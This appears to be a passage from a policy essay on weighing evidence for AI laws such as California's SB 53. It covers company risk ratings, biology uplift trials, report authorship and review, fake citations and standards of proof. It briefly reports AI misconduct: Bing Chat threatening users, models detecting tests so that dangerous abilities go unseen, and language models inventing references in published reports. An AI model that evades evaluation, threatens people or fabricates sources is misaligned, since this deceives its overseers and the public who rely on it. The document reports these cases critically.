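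The researchers suggest several reasons why a model can score very well on a test but help so little in a laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. In the trial, the models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

On computer-based tasks, by contrast, novices with AI did far better. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested them on a set of biology tests that included the virology test, and its headline figure is that they were "4.16×" more accurate. Tracing that figure is useful because 4.16 is a ratio of odds, while accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. AI gave no clear advantage on one test, which asked for long answers about virology.

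These results are compatible, since a model can help a beginner answer a question without helping much at the laboratory bench. The o3 claim therefore deserves a high grade as evidence that the model had a great deal of practical knowledge, but a low grade as evidence that it would help a novice make a weapon. The trial does not rule out such help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested novices with mid-2025 models and left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

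### Risk levels that companies give their own models

The California Report includes several company ratings, among them the "Medium" in OpenAI's system card. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model might need a set of protections called ASL-3. At the time, the company required these for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks.

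A company's risk rating, such as OpenAI's "Medium" or Google's early warning, combines a test score with the company's own rule for turning scores into levels. These two ratings are on different scales, which the companies wrote themselves and can rewrite, so nobody can tell from them which company's model is more dangerous.

It is also unclear which way a company would be tempted to shade the result, since a low rating makes regulation look less urgent and a high one makes the product look powerful. Actions a company takes at its own expense are harder to fake. Anthropic added safeguards to its next major model, Claude Opus 4. Bommasani and colleagues write that it did so because it "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed". The second "not" is a mistake, because the sentence makes sense only if the company could not rule out that the safeguards *were* needed. Adding them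 was a precaution under uncertainty, and a legislator should not cite it as a finding that the model could help someone build a weapon.

The forecasts in these documents also vary in quality. Anthropic's was about its next model and Google's was about the next few months, so readers could soon check both against what happened. OpenAI's was about the "near future", which sets no date by which to check it.

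System cards are much better evidence about companies than about the dangers they rate. They can show that a company runs certain tests and considers a danger serious enough to plan for. This helps in estimating the cost of a disclosure rule, since Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies already produce much of the information such a rule would require. The ratings get a low grade as evidence of how large the danger is until outsiders can repeat the tests.

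### Established evidence and growing evidence

The International AI Safety Report classes scams, bias, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, unreliable output and privacy violations as established risks. Its "unclear but growing" group contains biological attacks, large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control.

These labels grade the evidence for each risk, not how serious the risk is. "Established" means that the harm has happened, regardless of how often or how severe it was. "Unclear but growing" covers both the strength of the evidence and its direction, and checking the direction requires evidence from at least two dates. Experts also read the same evidence very differently. Some think the risks with unclear evidence are decades away, while others think society-wide harm could come within months.

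SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, so nearly all of its support has to come from the group with unclear evidence. Solid research on AI scams is a good reason to pass a law about scams, but not a law about biological weapons. A bill's author who writes that "the evidence of harm from AI is well established" may be quoting the synthesis correctly but citing evidence about harms the bill doesn't address.

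The sorting is also nearly two years old. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) have since published a new edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with Bommasani among the contributors. Hong and colleagues cite it when they write that researchers have understudied whether high scores on biology tests lead to better work by people in real laboratories. The o3 claim would need that link to support a law about weapons. A legislator who wants to rely on the two groups today should first check each risk against the 2026 edition.

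### What the historical cases can show

Bommasani and colleagues devote about ten pages to history. They focus on the early internet, tobacco and the energy industry, and add short cases on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, where they think regulation worked well.

According to the report, its industry studies focus on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and draw on newspapers, journal articles and government documents from those times as well as later histories. This explains how the report studied each industry but not why it covers these industries. The focus on such moments also builds in part of the answer, because a collection of moments when regulation could have made a difference will naturally suggest that regulation makes a difference.

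A balanced set of cases would also include rules that failed or did harm, and technologies that turned out fine with little regulation. The main cases describe governments that did too little or acted too late, and the short cases describe rules that worked. Some commenters objected that the draft left out policy failures, and they suggested other cases. Bommasani and colleagues printed the objection and said they held different views on many of the criticisms. Their list of changes to the chapter mentions incentives and the relationship between state and federal law, but no failed policy.

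Oddly, the report does discuss failures in other chapters. It mentions an AI rule in New York that may have failed because companies could decide whether it covered them. It also cites evidence that people often do not report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. For SB 53, which relies on companies to report their own incidents, these examples are more useful than most of the history chapter.

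A single case can prove that something is possible. For example, the tobacco companies' files prove that an industry can hide what it knows about its product's harms. They cannot show how common this is, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves call the tobacco case "particularly egregious".

The internet case supports the claim that early design choices are hard to reverse. The evidence for what happened is good. Researchers were writing about the difficulty of securing computer systems by 1976, and in 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, compromised 5–10% of machines on the internet within a day. The claim that early rules would have produced a safer internet is much less certain, because nobody has observed an internet that developed under such rules. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the same design choices made the internet's benefits possible, so stricter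 rules might have reduced those benefits.

Their estimate of the damage is also inconsistent. They write that the missed opportunity costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but in the next sentence they put consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP. In an economy of about $30 trillion, even the lower figure is about $270 billion.

Bommasani and colleagues draw lessons about independent assessment and simulations from the energy industry. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures. Exxon's researchers later modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. But academics outside the industry had reached similar projections, as Bommasani and colleagues note. Governments therefore already had much of the information, and outside checks on the companies might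 not have changed what they did with it. The case for simulations also benefits from hindsight, because these simulations turned out to be right. Bommasani and colleagues are also inconsistent about how strong the companies' evidence was. They call it "conclusive" in one passage and describe the consequences it documented as "speculative" in another.

Among the short cases, seat belts have the best evidence, a federal estimate that they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades. For pesticides, Bommasani and colleagues cite the $59.4 billion that California's farms took in during 2023. This figure suggests that farming can thrive under regulation, but it doesn't measure how much illness the rules prevented. They also write that building codes have balanced safety and economic output. They support this by saying that homes get built every day, but give no figures for how the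 codes affect the price or number of homes.

The report acknowledges several limits to its historical comparisons. AI developers can test their systems in isolation and have more control over how they release them than the internet's designers had. A state can inspect buildings and cars within its borders, but AI crosses borders easily. Wearing a seat belt directly protects the driver, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole. These caveats weaken the hopeful cases at least as much as the alarming ones. The history deserves a moderate grade as a warning of how companies might behave and a low grade as a prediction of what any particular rule would achieve.

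### How quickly capability claims age

In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues wrote that, according to most experts, AI models could not "independently execute long-term projects, such as multi-day programming or research tasks". They took this claim from the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, so it was five months old when they published it and a year old when SB 53 took effect.

That limit is out of date for programming. In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A legislator should check the claim about research separately, because an agent could manage one kind of long project and fail at the other.

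The report also lists things that models *could* do, such as solving textbook problems in mathematics and science up to graduate level. That is still true, but it now greatly understates what the best models can do. Claims that AI can do something tend to stay true because later models usually keep the ability, but a claim that AI cannot do something may become false with the next release. Legislators should therefore be most suspicious of old claims about limits, including reassuring ones.

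The same suspicion applies to the novice trial. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, so their participants used models that companies have since replaced. The trial is still good evidence about those models, but it cannot show how much a novice would gain from the models of late 2026.

Recording when evidence was gathered, as well as when it was published, shows this kind of ageing. Developers submitted their answers for the 2024 transparency index in February of that year, so the averages in the California Report were almost two years old when SB 53 took effect. The history of tobacco regulation will not go out of date in this way, but the comparison with AI might if AI companies start to behave differently.

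Evidence that AI systems have passed a limit described in a report does not strengthen every argument for regulation. Agents can now finish long programming tasks, but this is weak evidence about whether a beginner could grow a virus with their help. Finding out would take a new laboratory trial with new models.

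## How to judge who wrote a report and how it was checked

Few legislators could rerun a laboratory trial or rescore a transparency index, but any of them can find out who wrote a report and who checked it. The answers won't show whether a particular claim is true. They do help a reader guess how readily the authors would have endorsed a false one, and the value of an expert endorsement depends heavily on that. These are the questions to ask, roughly in the order in which a report comes about:

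1. Who commissioned the report, and what did they ask?
2. Who chose the authors?
3. What interests do the authors have in the answer?
4. Did they search for evidence by rules that someone else could follow?
5. Who reviewed the draft, and did anyone make the authors respond?
6. Can a reader see who disagreed?
7. Do the references exist?

### The commission and the question

Newsom chose the three leads of the California Report himself, and two of them came from universities that already worked with his administration. In Newsom's announcement, Chayes said she was honoured to continue "the partnership between UC Berkeley, Stanford and Governor Newsom", which followed a 2023 executive order. Newsom had just vetoed a bill, so he would presumably welcome a report that found a better approach, and his partners would know that. If the leads felt any pressure, it had little effect, since their principles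 were close to the bill he had rejected.

Newsom had asked for a trajectory analysis of frontier models, but Bommasani and colleagues describe the request as one for help with "an effective approach to support the deployment, use, and governance" of generative AI. That is a request for policy advice, and they mostly supplied policy advice. They also say they left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental effects of data centres and many kinds of misuse. A legislator therefore cannot treat the omission of job losses from the report as a finding that jobs are safe.

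The question a report is asked to answer sometimes assumes part of its conclusion. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a commission that would report to the US Congress on four questions, including what the federal government's role should be and what duties developers should have. She thinks the debate over whether government needs to act "should be over". Such a commission could produce good evidence about how to regulate, but nobody could later cite its report as a finding that regulation was necessary.

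A similar problem affects *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the members of Parliament on the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules. The inquiry opened on 13 October 2026. A day later, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, promised that it would "propose the new rules Britain needs". The committee agreed its report four weeks after that. Byrne had decided that Britain needed new rules before he heard most of the evidence, though he may well have been right.

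### Authors and their interests

All 23 people credited on the California Report worked at Stanford, Berkeley or the Carnegie Endowment, the institutions of the three leads, though they took part in a personal capacity. Colleagues are more likely than strangers to share blind spots.

Governments made it harder for any one of them to choose who wrote the International AI Safety Report. They commissioned it at a summit in Britain in 2023, and Bommasani writes that 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, nominated its advisory panel. Politicians write the Commons committee's reports. Seven of its eleven members are Labour, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats. Agreement across parties is useful evidence that a proposal is politically acceptable, but it is weak evidence about biology or computer security.

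Financial interests are the next thing to check. Li's AI company, World Labs, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024). SB 1047 set its threshold at $100 million in training costs, so a company with that much money could conceivably have come under it one day. Li had also written an op-ed arguing that the bill would harm American innovation. The title page of the California Report gives only her Stanford affiliation.

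These interests make Li's name more persuasive where the report supports new duties on AI companies, such as disclosure and incident reporting, and less persuasive where its recommendations would require little of them.

Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026, seven months after the final report. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as an independent body that helps the company achieve its public benefit mission. The appointment is not evidence that he favoured Anthropic in 2025, but anyone who quotes him now on regulating AI companies ought to mention it.

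Authors can also have a stake in their own earlier research, which is easier to overlook. The California Report relies heavily on two earlier works that some of its authors helped produce. Bommasani, Percy Liang and Daniel Zhang worked on the transparency index, and four of the 23 authors (Bommasani, Liang, Dawn Song and Inioluwa Deborah Raji) helped write the International AI Safety Report. The California Report's chapter on incident reporting also builds on a federal advisory committee's recommendation, and a footnote discloses that some of the report's authors wrote that recommendation.

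Experts in a small field can hardly avoid citing their own work. The people who built an index know its details best, but they are also the least likely to doubt that it measures something important. A reader who notices that the California Report and the index share authors has a reason to open the index and check what the report omitted, such as the index's much better overall average.

### How the authors found their evidence

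In a systematic review, researchers write down in advance which databases they will search, which terms they will use and how they will decide which studies to include. Another team can then repeat the search, and critics can check whether the researchers followed their rules when they left out an inconvenient study.

According to Bommasani, the International AI Safety Report did not require its sources to be peer-reviewed. Its writers used their own judgement to pick high-quality work, considering its originality, its impact and how openly it described its methods, limitations and opposing views. This was probably sensible, because requiring peer review would have excluded much of the newest AI research. But two careful teams using their judgement could choose different studies, and the California Report has the same weakness wherever it relies on the international one. If neither report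 mentions a study, a legislator should not assume that the writers read it and judged it to be poor.

A parliamentary committee gathers much of its evidence by inviting people to speak, so its witness list partly serves the purpose of a literature search. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels for 13 October 2026. Four researchers and safety specialists spoke first, followed by representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and then by officials, including the director of the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of the first panel had left AI companies over safety concerns, and the committee put their evidence directly to the companies an hour later. Few written reviews let critics and companies contradict each other so directly.

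The committee also numbers every question its members ask and cites answers by number. This makes its claims unusually easy to trace, though it doesn't make them any stronger. For example, the committee writes that Britain could become a global leader in exporting AI assurance, meaning services that test and certify AI systems. The footnote refers to questions 6 and 7 in the transcript of an April hearing, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), where the only witnesses were two professors, Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall. A reader can see within minutes that the claim rests on what one or two people said at a hearing.

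### Reviewers, commenters and replies

Bommasani and colleagues name 24 people who reviewed their draft. The list includes researchers who publicly disagree about AI risk, such as Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, and no reviewer is listed as affiliated with an AI company. But ten of the 24 were at Berkeley, including four in the college whose dean, Chayes, is a lead author of the report, which makes it harder for them to criticise it bluntly. The people listed commented on the draft but did not necessarily agree with the result.

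The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private organisation that advises the federal government, have a stricter procedure for their "consensus studies", such as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which deals with AI and biosecurity. The sponsor pays and helps to frame the question, but the Academies appoint the committee, publish the provisional names for comment and ask members about conflicts of interest. Outside experts then review a confidential draft. The committee must respond to their comments, and someone outside the committee checks the responses before publication.

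In California, the authors judged their own replies to the feedback, and their chapter on it describes no outside referee. The advantage was speed, which matters because some claims about AI go out of date in months. The authors finished less than nine months after the veto, whereas a National Academies study often takes well over a year.

The public could comment too. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the 60-odd submissions. Bommasani and colleagues summarise these without names, in line with the privacy terms of their feedback form, so a reader has to guess who made which criticism. Companies often complain about the costs of transparency, and they often ask to give sensitive information to the government in confidence, as some commenters did. Safety advocates are more likely to have asked how disclosure would lead to accountability, or to have proposed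 "red lines" that no developer may cross.

The authors changed the report in response to comments. Some commenters said that AI had advanced since the draft, and the final version adds several paragraphs of evidence about risks. It also acknowledges that forcing companies to disclose information may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It discusses protection for whistleblowers who are not employees, and clarifies that the proposed legal safe harbours are for outside researchers, not AI companies. When commenters complained that "incident" and "harm" had no precise definitions, the authors put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that large numbers of trivial reports would not hide the serious ones.

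The comments conflicted on using training computation to decide which models a law covers. Some people called such thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the authors to reject them more firmly. The authors strengthened their criticism of relying on computation alone. They do not say how many people took each side, and the outcome matches a position Bommasani had published in 2023. In his later paper, he writes that the scientific literature on thresholds shows "a clear lack of consensus". A legislator should read the report's advice on thresholds as one informed side of a continuing dispute.

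Several commenters doubted that California's government had enough technical expertise to regulate AI, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible at all. The authors give no real answer and list this among the topics outside their scope. But their case for disclosure partly depends on the state's expertise, because incident reports are of little use if nobody in government can interpret them.

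### What commenters bring to regulators

Most of the California submissions are private, so outsiders cannot check which groups supplied evidence and which supplied only opinions. US federal agencies usually publish the comments they receive, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses those comments to study which groups supply evidence.

The researchers found 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, from 10 agencies, that had each led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments in total. Removing comments shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text left 2,664. The researchers then used a language model to extract the citations and tested it against 4,813 passages they had labelled by hand. It did fairly well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.86 on a measure that penalises both missed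 and false citations, where 1 is perfect.

Comments from universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as comments of the same length from businesses. The ratio was 2.3 for civil society groups, 2.2 for government bodies, 1.7 for trade associations and about 0.6 for individuals. The gap between universities and businesses was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often.

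Commenters of every kind cited their own organisations. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% did so at least once, but 38 of them made more than half of the 3,817 self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. By that standard, it is ordinary for the California authors to cite their own work. About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not passed peer review when the comment was submitted.

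These numbers are evidence against the common fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature, though Tran and colleagues note that companies can also exert influence in other ways, such as lobbying and testimony. Their claim that businesses most often refer to their own research doesn't match their data, in which self-citations made up 40.3% of the research that universities cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses. Businesses stood out because 64.1% of their self-citations were to preprints.

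The title comes from a distinction between an honest broker, who gives policymakers more options to consider, and an issue advocate, who argues for one option. Tran and colleagues class civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source. This doesn't follow, since an advocacy group can cite many kinds of source in favour of a single option. The researchers did not record which options a comment supported or how it used each citation, and they could not measure whether regulators were persuaded. An agency official can use the study to decide whose comments are likely to cite useful sources, but would still have to read those sources.

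### Published dissent and the NeurIPS proposal

Reviewers and authors can disagree without readers knowing. The California Report's summary of criticism covers only outside feedback, so it doesn't show whether the 23 authors disagreed among themselves. By contrast, a member of a National Academies committee can publish a dissent, and the Commons committee publishes formal minutes that record any votes on the text.

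Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the AI research conference, should lead scientific consensus on AI policy, partly to make disagreement visible. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate its authors, and a bureau of experts selects among them for expertise and for balance of region, gender and discipline. Authors declare conflicts of interest at the start and work by discussion, without voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and can publish dissenting comments. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

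He suggests that NeurIPS begin with low-cost trials: a standing working group that meets all year, a special track for papers that reconcile conflicting evidence, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after. These could first address which tests of AI models are trustworthy and how to set thresholds, both largely technical questions that legislators keep having to answer.

Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is outside the conference's scope. He replies that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy, and that he has chosen questions that depend on scientific expertise rather than ideology. He expects others to say that AI researchers disagree too much. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who cannot agree on a risk may still agree on how to measure it.

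Funding is a more serious problem. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry and that the industry is well represented in the conference's leadership. He thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But a conference can't replace its sponsors as easily as it can reassign a paper to a reviewer without a conflict.

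Consensus also has a drawback for laws about catastrophe. Critics of the IPCC, whom Bommasani cites, say that seeking agreement favours the expected outcome and plays down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus process could give legislators reliable advice on how to test a model but very guarded advice on the dangers SB 53 addresses. On those dangers, a clear account of who disagrees and why may be more useful than a statement everyone accepts.

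### References that do not exist

Checking that a cited work exists is the easiest of these checks. It has become much more necessary since people began using language models to help write reports, because the models can produce a convincing title, author and journal for a paper that does not exist.

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte had to correct a report that the Australian government had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for. The report was about the country's automated system for penalising welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who studies health and welfare law, noticed a reference to a book supposedly by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, its title was outside her field, and she had not written it. Rudge found other false references and alerted the press. The report also contained an invented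 quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte then disclosed in a corrected version that its staff had used a language model, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

The Australian government and Deloitte both said that the corrections did not affect the recommendations. That may be true, but it is an odd defence, because it implies that the removed references never supported the recommendations.

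Reporters at NOTUS, a Washington news site, caught a similar case in May 2025. A commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, had published a report on children's health with more than 500 citations. The reporters looked them up and found that seven of the cited works did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who was listed as an author of one, told them she had not written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the report with a corrected version.

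Unlike Rudge, who needed to know his field, the NOTUS reporters mainly needed patience. Anyone can search for a title, check the supposed author's publication list and open the link. A legislative aide who spent two minutes on each of the California Report's 140 or so references could check them all in a day.

The works that matter most to that report, including the transparency index, the International AI Safety Report and the companies' system cards, are real and easy to find, but the list does contain mistakes. Its first entry, for the prosecution of the student who released the 1988 internet worm, *United States v. Morris*, wrongly attributes the 1991 decision to a federal trial court in Manhattan and cites page 436 of volume 928 of the *Federal Supplement*. The decision came from a federal appeals court and begins on page 504 of volume 928 of the *Federal Reporter*. The case is real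 and the error does not affect the argument, but a lawyer who followed the citation would look in the wrong series.

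## How much evidence is enough to legislate

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 left open how much empirical evidence a bill needs. Two legislators can read the same report, trust it equally and still disagree about whether it justifies a bill. They may disagree about whether passing an unnecessary law would be worse than failing to pass a necessary one.

### The case for waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements of the view it opposes. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, and several colleagues wrote in an open letter against SB 1047 that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties, and that the bill could harm American competitiveness. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to their existing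 rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk, such as human extinction, may come too late to be useful. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and that some conceivable risks, such as alien invasion, get little attention. To rank AI among other dangers, governments would need to know how likely it is to cause such a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor say in their book *AI Snake Oil* that there are no past data from which to calibrate an estimate.

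The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends that governments reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It argues that drastic measures premised on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse. A 2026 follow-up from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society.

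Their scepticism also applies to their own forecast. If nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, it is hard to be confident that strict rules would raise it. Resilience is easier to defend because measures such as better computer security are useful whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. But Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against AI risks, so a legislator who demands strong evidence before regulating companies should hesitate over many of them too.

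### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The California Report quotes an earlier version of this passage. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the same dilemma, but this is not independent confirmation, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel.

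The UN panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks AI could complete would have become roughly four to thirteen times longer in the fifteen months between Newsom's veto of SB 53's predecessor and the date SB 53 took effect.

Some of the evidence may get worse with time, though people who want to wait usually assume it will get better. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. AI companies also don't share much of what they know, and their best internal models are more capable than the ones outsiders can study. Waiting will not fix either problem unless somebody uses the time to build better tests or gets the companies to share more.

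How bad each mistake would be also depends on whether it can be undone. A legislature can repeal a rule or give it an expiry date, though companies may already have spent money or dropped a product because of it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published, once other people have downloaded it. This is a reason to accept weaker evidence for a duty to test such a model before release than for a duty that could wait until afterwards.

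### Demands for proof in earlier disputes

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation. They draw on *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, which covers tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each dispute, business interests promoted biased research and told the public there wasn't yet enough evidence to act. Casper and colleagues also ask readers to guess who wrote three unlabelled quotations. One comes from a doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from Lofgren's letter.

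The quotations sound alike, but that is weak evidence against Lofgren. The four disputes, like the California Report's cases, are a skewed sample because the danger turned out to be real in all of them. People who rightly demand proof of an imaginary danger may sound the same.

Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant sometimes threatened users after its launch in February 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem without ever publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure. For example, they can fairly easily stop a language model from making openly hateful statements, but the subtler biases that remain are harder to detect.

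A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Even if every flight had carried a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would have been about 39% (0.9⁹).

Money may also skew the evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others, did not disclose five authors' ties to companies, according to Casper and colleagues. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California Report. A note added to *A Path* states that several authors had unlisted affiliations but does not name the affiliations.

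The skew shows that a lack of evidence for some harm means little if nobody was in a position to find it. This doesn't mean that AI is more dangerous than the evidence suggests, and researchers who work on AI safety may have their own reasons to publish alarming results.

### Rules that produce evidence

In a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, *A Path* asks for a "high evidentiary standard" when a policy is "highly committal". This leaves room for a lower standard when a policy commits the government to less. Casper and colleagues draw a similar line between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring printed nutrition facts is process regulation.

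They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will help reduce the uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues reason the same way in the California Report, where they call measures such as disclosure and incident reporting evidence-generating policy.

So the two groups are closer than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues mainly object that *A Path* is vague. Its four milestones are a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a blueprint for matching policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as reaching any of them. They propose 15 goals instead, and compare what seven jurisdictions had done about each by February 2025:

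| Goal | In place | Partly in place |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes that study AI risks | Canada, EU, South Korea, UK, US | – |
| Registration of frontier models | China, EU, South Korea | – |
| Documents on a model's intended uses and basic facts | EU | China, South Korea |
| Internal risk assessments | EU, South Korea | China |
| Independent risk assessments | – | China, EU, South Korea |
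| Plans to reduce risks to society | EU | China, South Korea |
| Reports on use and effects after release | EU | – |
| Documents on security measures | EU | China |
| Documents on computing resources | – | EU |
| Documents on shutdown procedures | – | EU |
| Access to these documents for the public and officials | – | China, EU, South Korea |
| Power for courts to compare developers' documents | – | – |
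| Labels on AI-generated content | China | EU, South Korea |
| Whistleblower protections | China, EU | – |
| Incident reporting | EU | – |

The table leaves out proposals, and Brazil had only proposals. The EU had fully or partly adopted 14 of the 15 goals, while Canada, the UK and the US federal government had adopted only the first goal. California has since adopted at least three of the other goals through SB 53: published safety plans, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

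The number of laws does not measure how much anyone has learned from them. Bengio and colleagues think recent transparency and incident-reporting rules may give policymakers more relevant information, but say the rules are too new for anyone to be sure how useful they will be.

Casper and colleagues expect developers to complain about the burden. They reply that paperwork is far less burdensome than a ban, and that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. But a law that requires what companies already do will produce little new evidence, unless it covers companies that have made no such promises or stops the others from breaking theirs. Some of the goals also go beyond paperwork. If courts can compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, the developer may lose a lawsuit it would otherwise have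 won.

Another objection is that process rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers to go further. They add that a democratic society should not be shielded from information about what it consumes.

They also defend using computation or cost to decide which developers a process rule covers. They say a company that has to register a harmless model by mistake loses only some time on paperwork. That addresses the objection that such thresholds cover too much, but Newsom mainly worried that SB 1047's threshold would miss dangerous small models. A registration rule with the same threshold would produce no evidence about those models.

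The wording of a disclosure rule matters too. Lawyers commonly warn companies not to write down dangers, because an engineer's email about a design flaw can help the other side in a lawsuit. If a law only made companies publish whatever risk assessments they had done, some might do fewer. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to have a duty to assess risks as well as to publish documents. A report that only finds AI companies too secretive does not show whether a law should require both.

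### Marginal risk

Casado's condition, that governments should first understand what AI adds to existing risks, is the marginal-risk test that Bommasani and colleagues also recommend. To apply it, a legislator has to name a particular harm, estimate how likely it is with and without the model, and take the difference. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did this for novices attempting virology tasks.

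How much evidence is enough depends heavily on what a model's risks are compared with. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agree that the risks of open-weight models should be judged against alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. But if the alternatives include last year's models, the standard becomes a little looser with every release. For example, if each of ten releases raised some risk by 10% over the one before, each increase would look small, but the risk would end up at about 2.6 times its original level. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation. Comparing every model with a search engine avoids the problem, provided that legislators keep to that comparison as people get used to AI.

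Legislators who wait for a precise estimate of marginal risk could wait a very long time. As late as August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still described the risk that open-weight models will add compared with closed ones as unclear. Casper and colleagues note that any forecast of future marginal risk will be partly speculative. The marginal risk test is very useful for ruling out bad arguments, such as citing a model's ability to repeat what is already in a textbook. But if governments had to satisfy it before passing any rule, it would block even the rules that could help them measure marginal risk.

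The total risk can also be large when the marginal risk from AI is small. If criminals can already order dangerous genetic material, a state might want sellers to screen orders even if AI adds almost nothing to the danger.

### Why the standard of proof involves values

Evidence can make a scientific claim very probable but never certain, so anyone who accepts one risks being wrong. Philosophers call this inductive risk. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that how sure scientists should be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Judging how serious a mistake would be is an ethical matter, so Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work.

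Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could avoid this by reporting probabilities and leaving the decisions to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the claim that it is 10%, and could be wrong about that too.

Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 to choices researchers make long before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists examining the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Researchers who count the doubtful slides as cancerous raise more false alarms, while those who count them as healthy miss more real cancers. A legislator who later sees only the estimated risk cannot tell which choice the researchers made.

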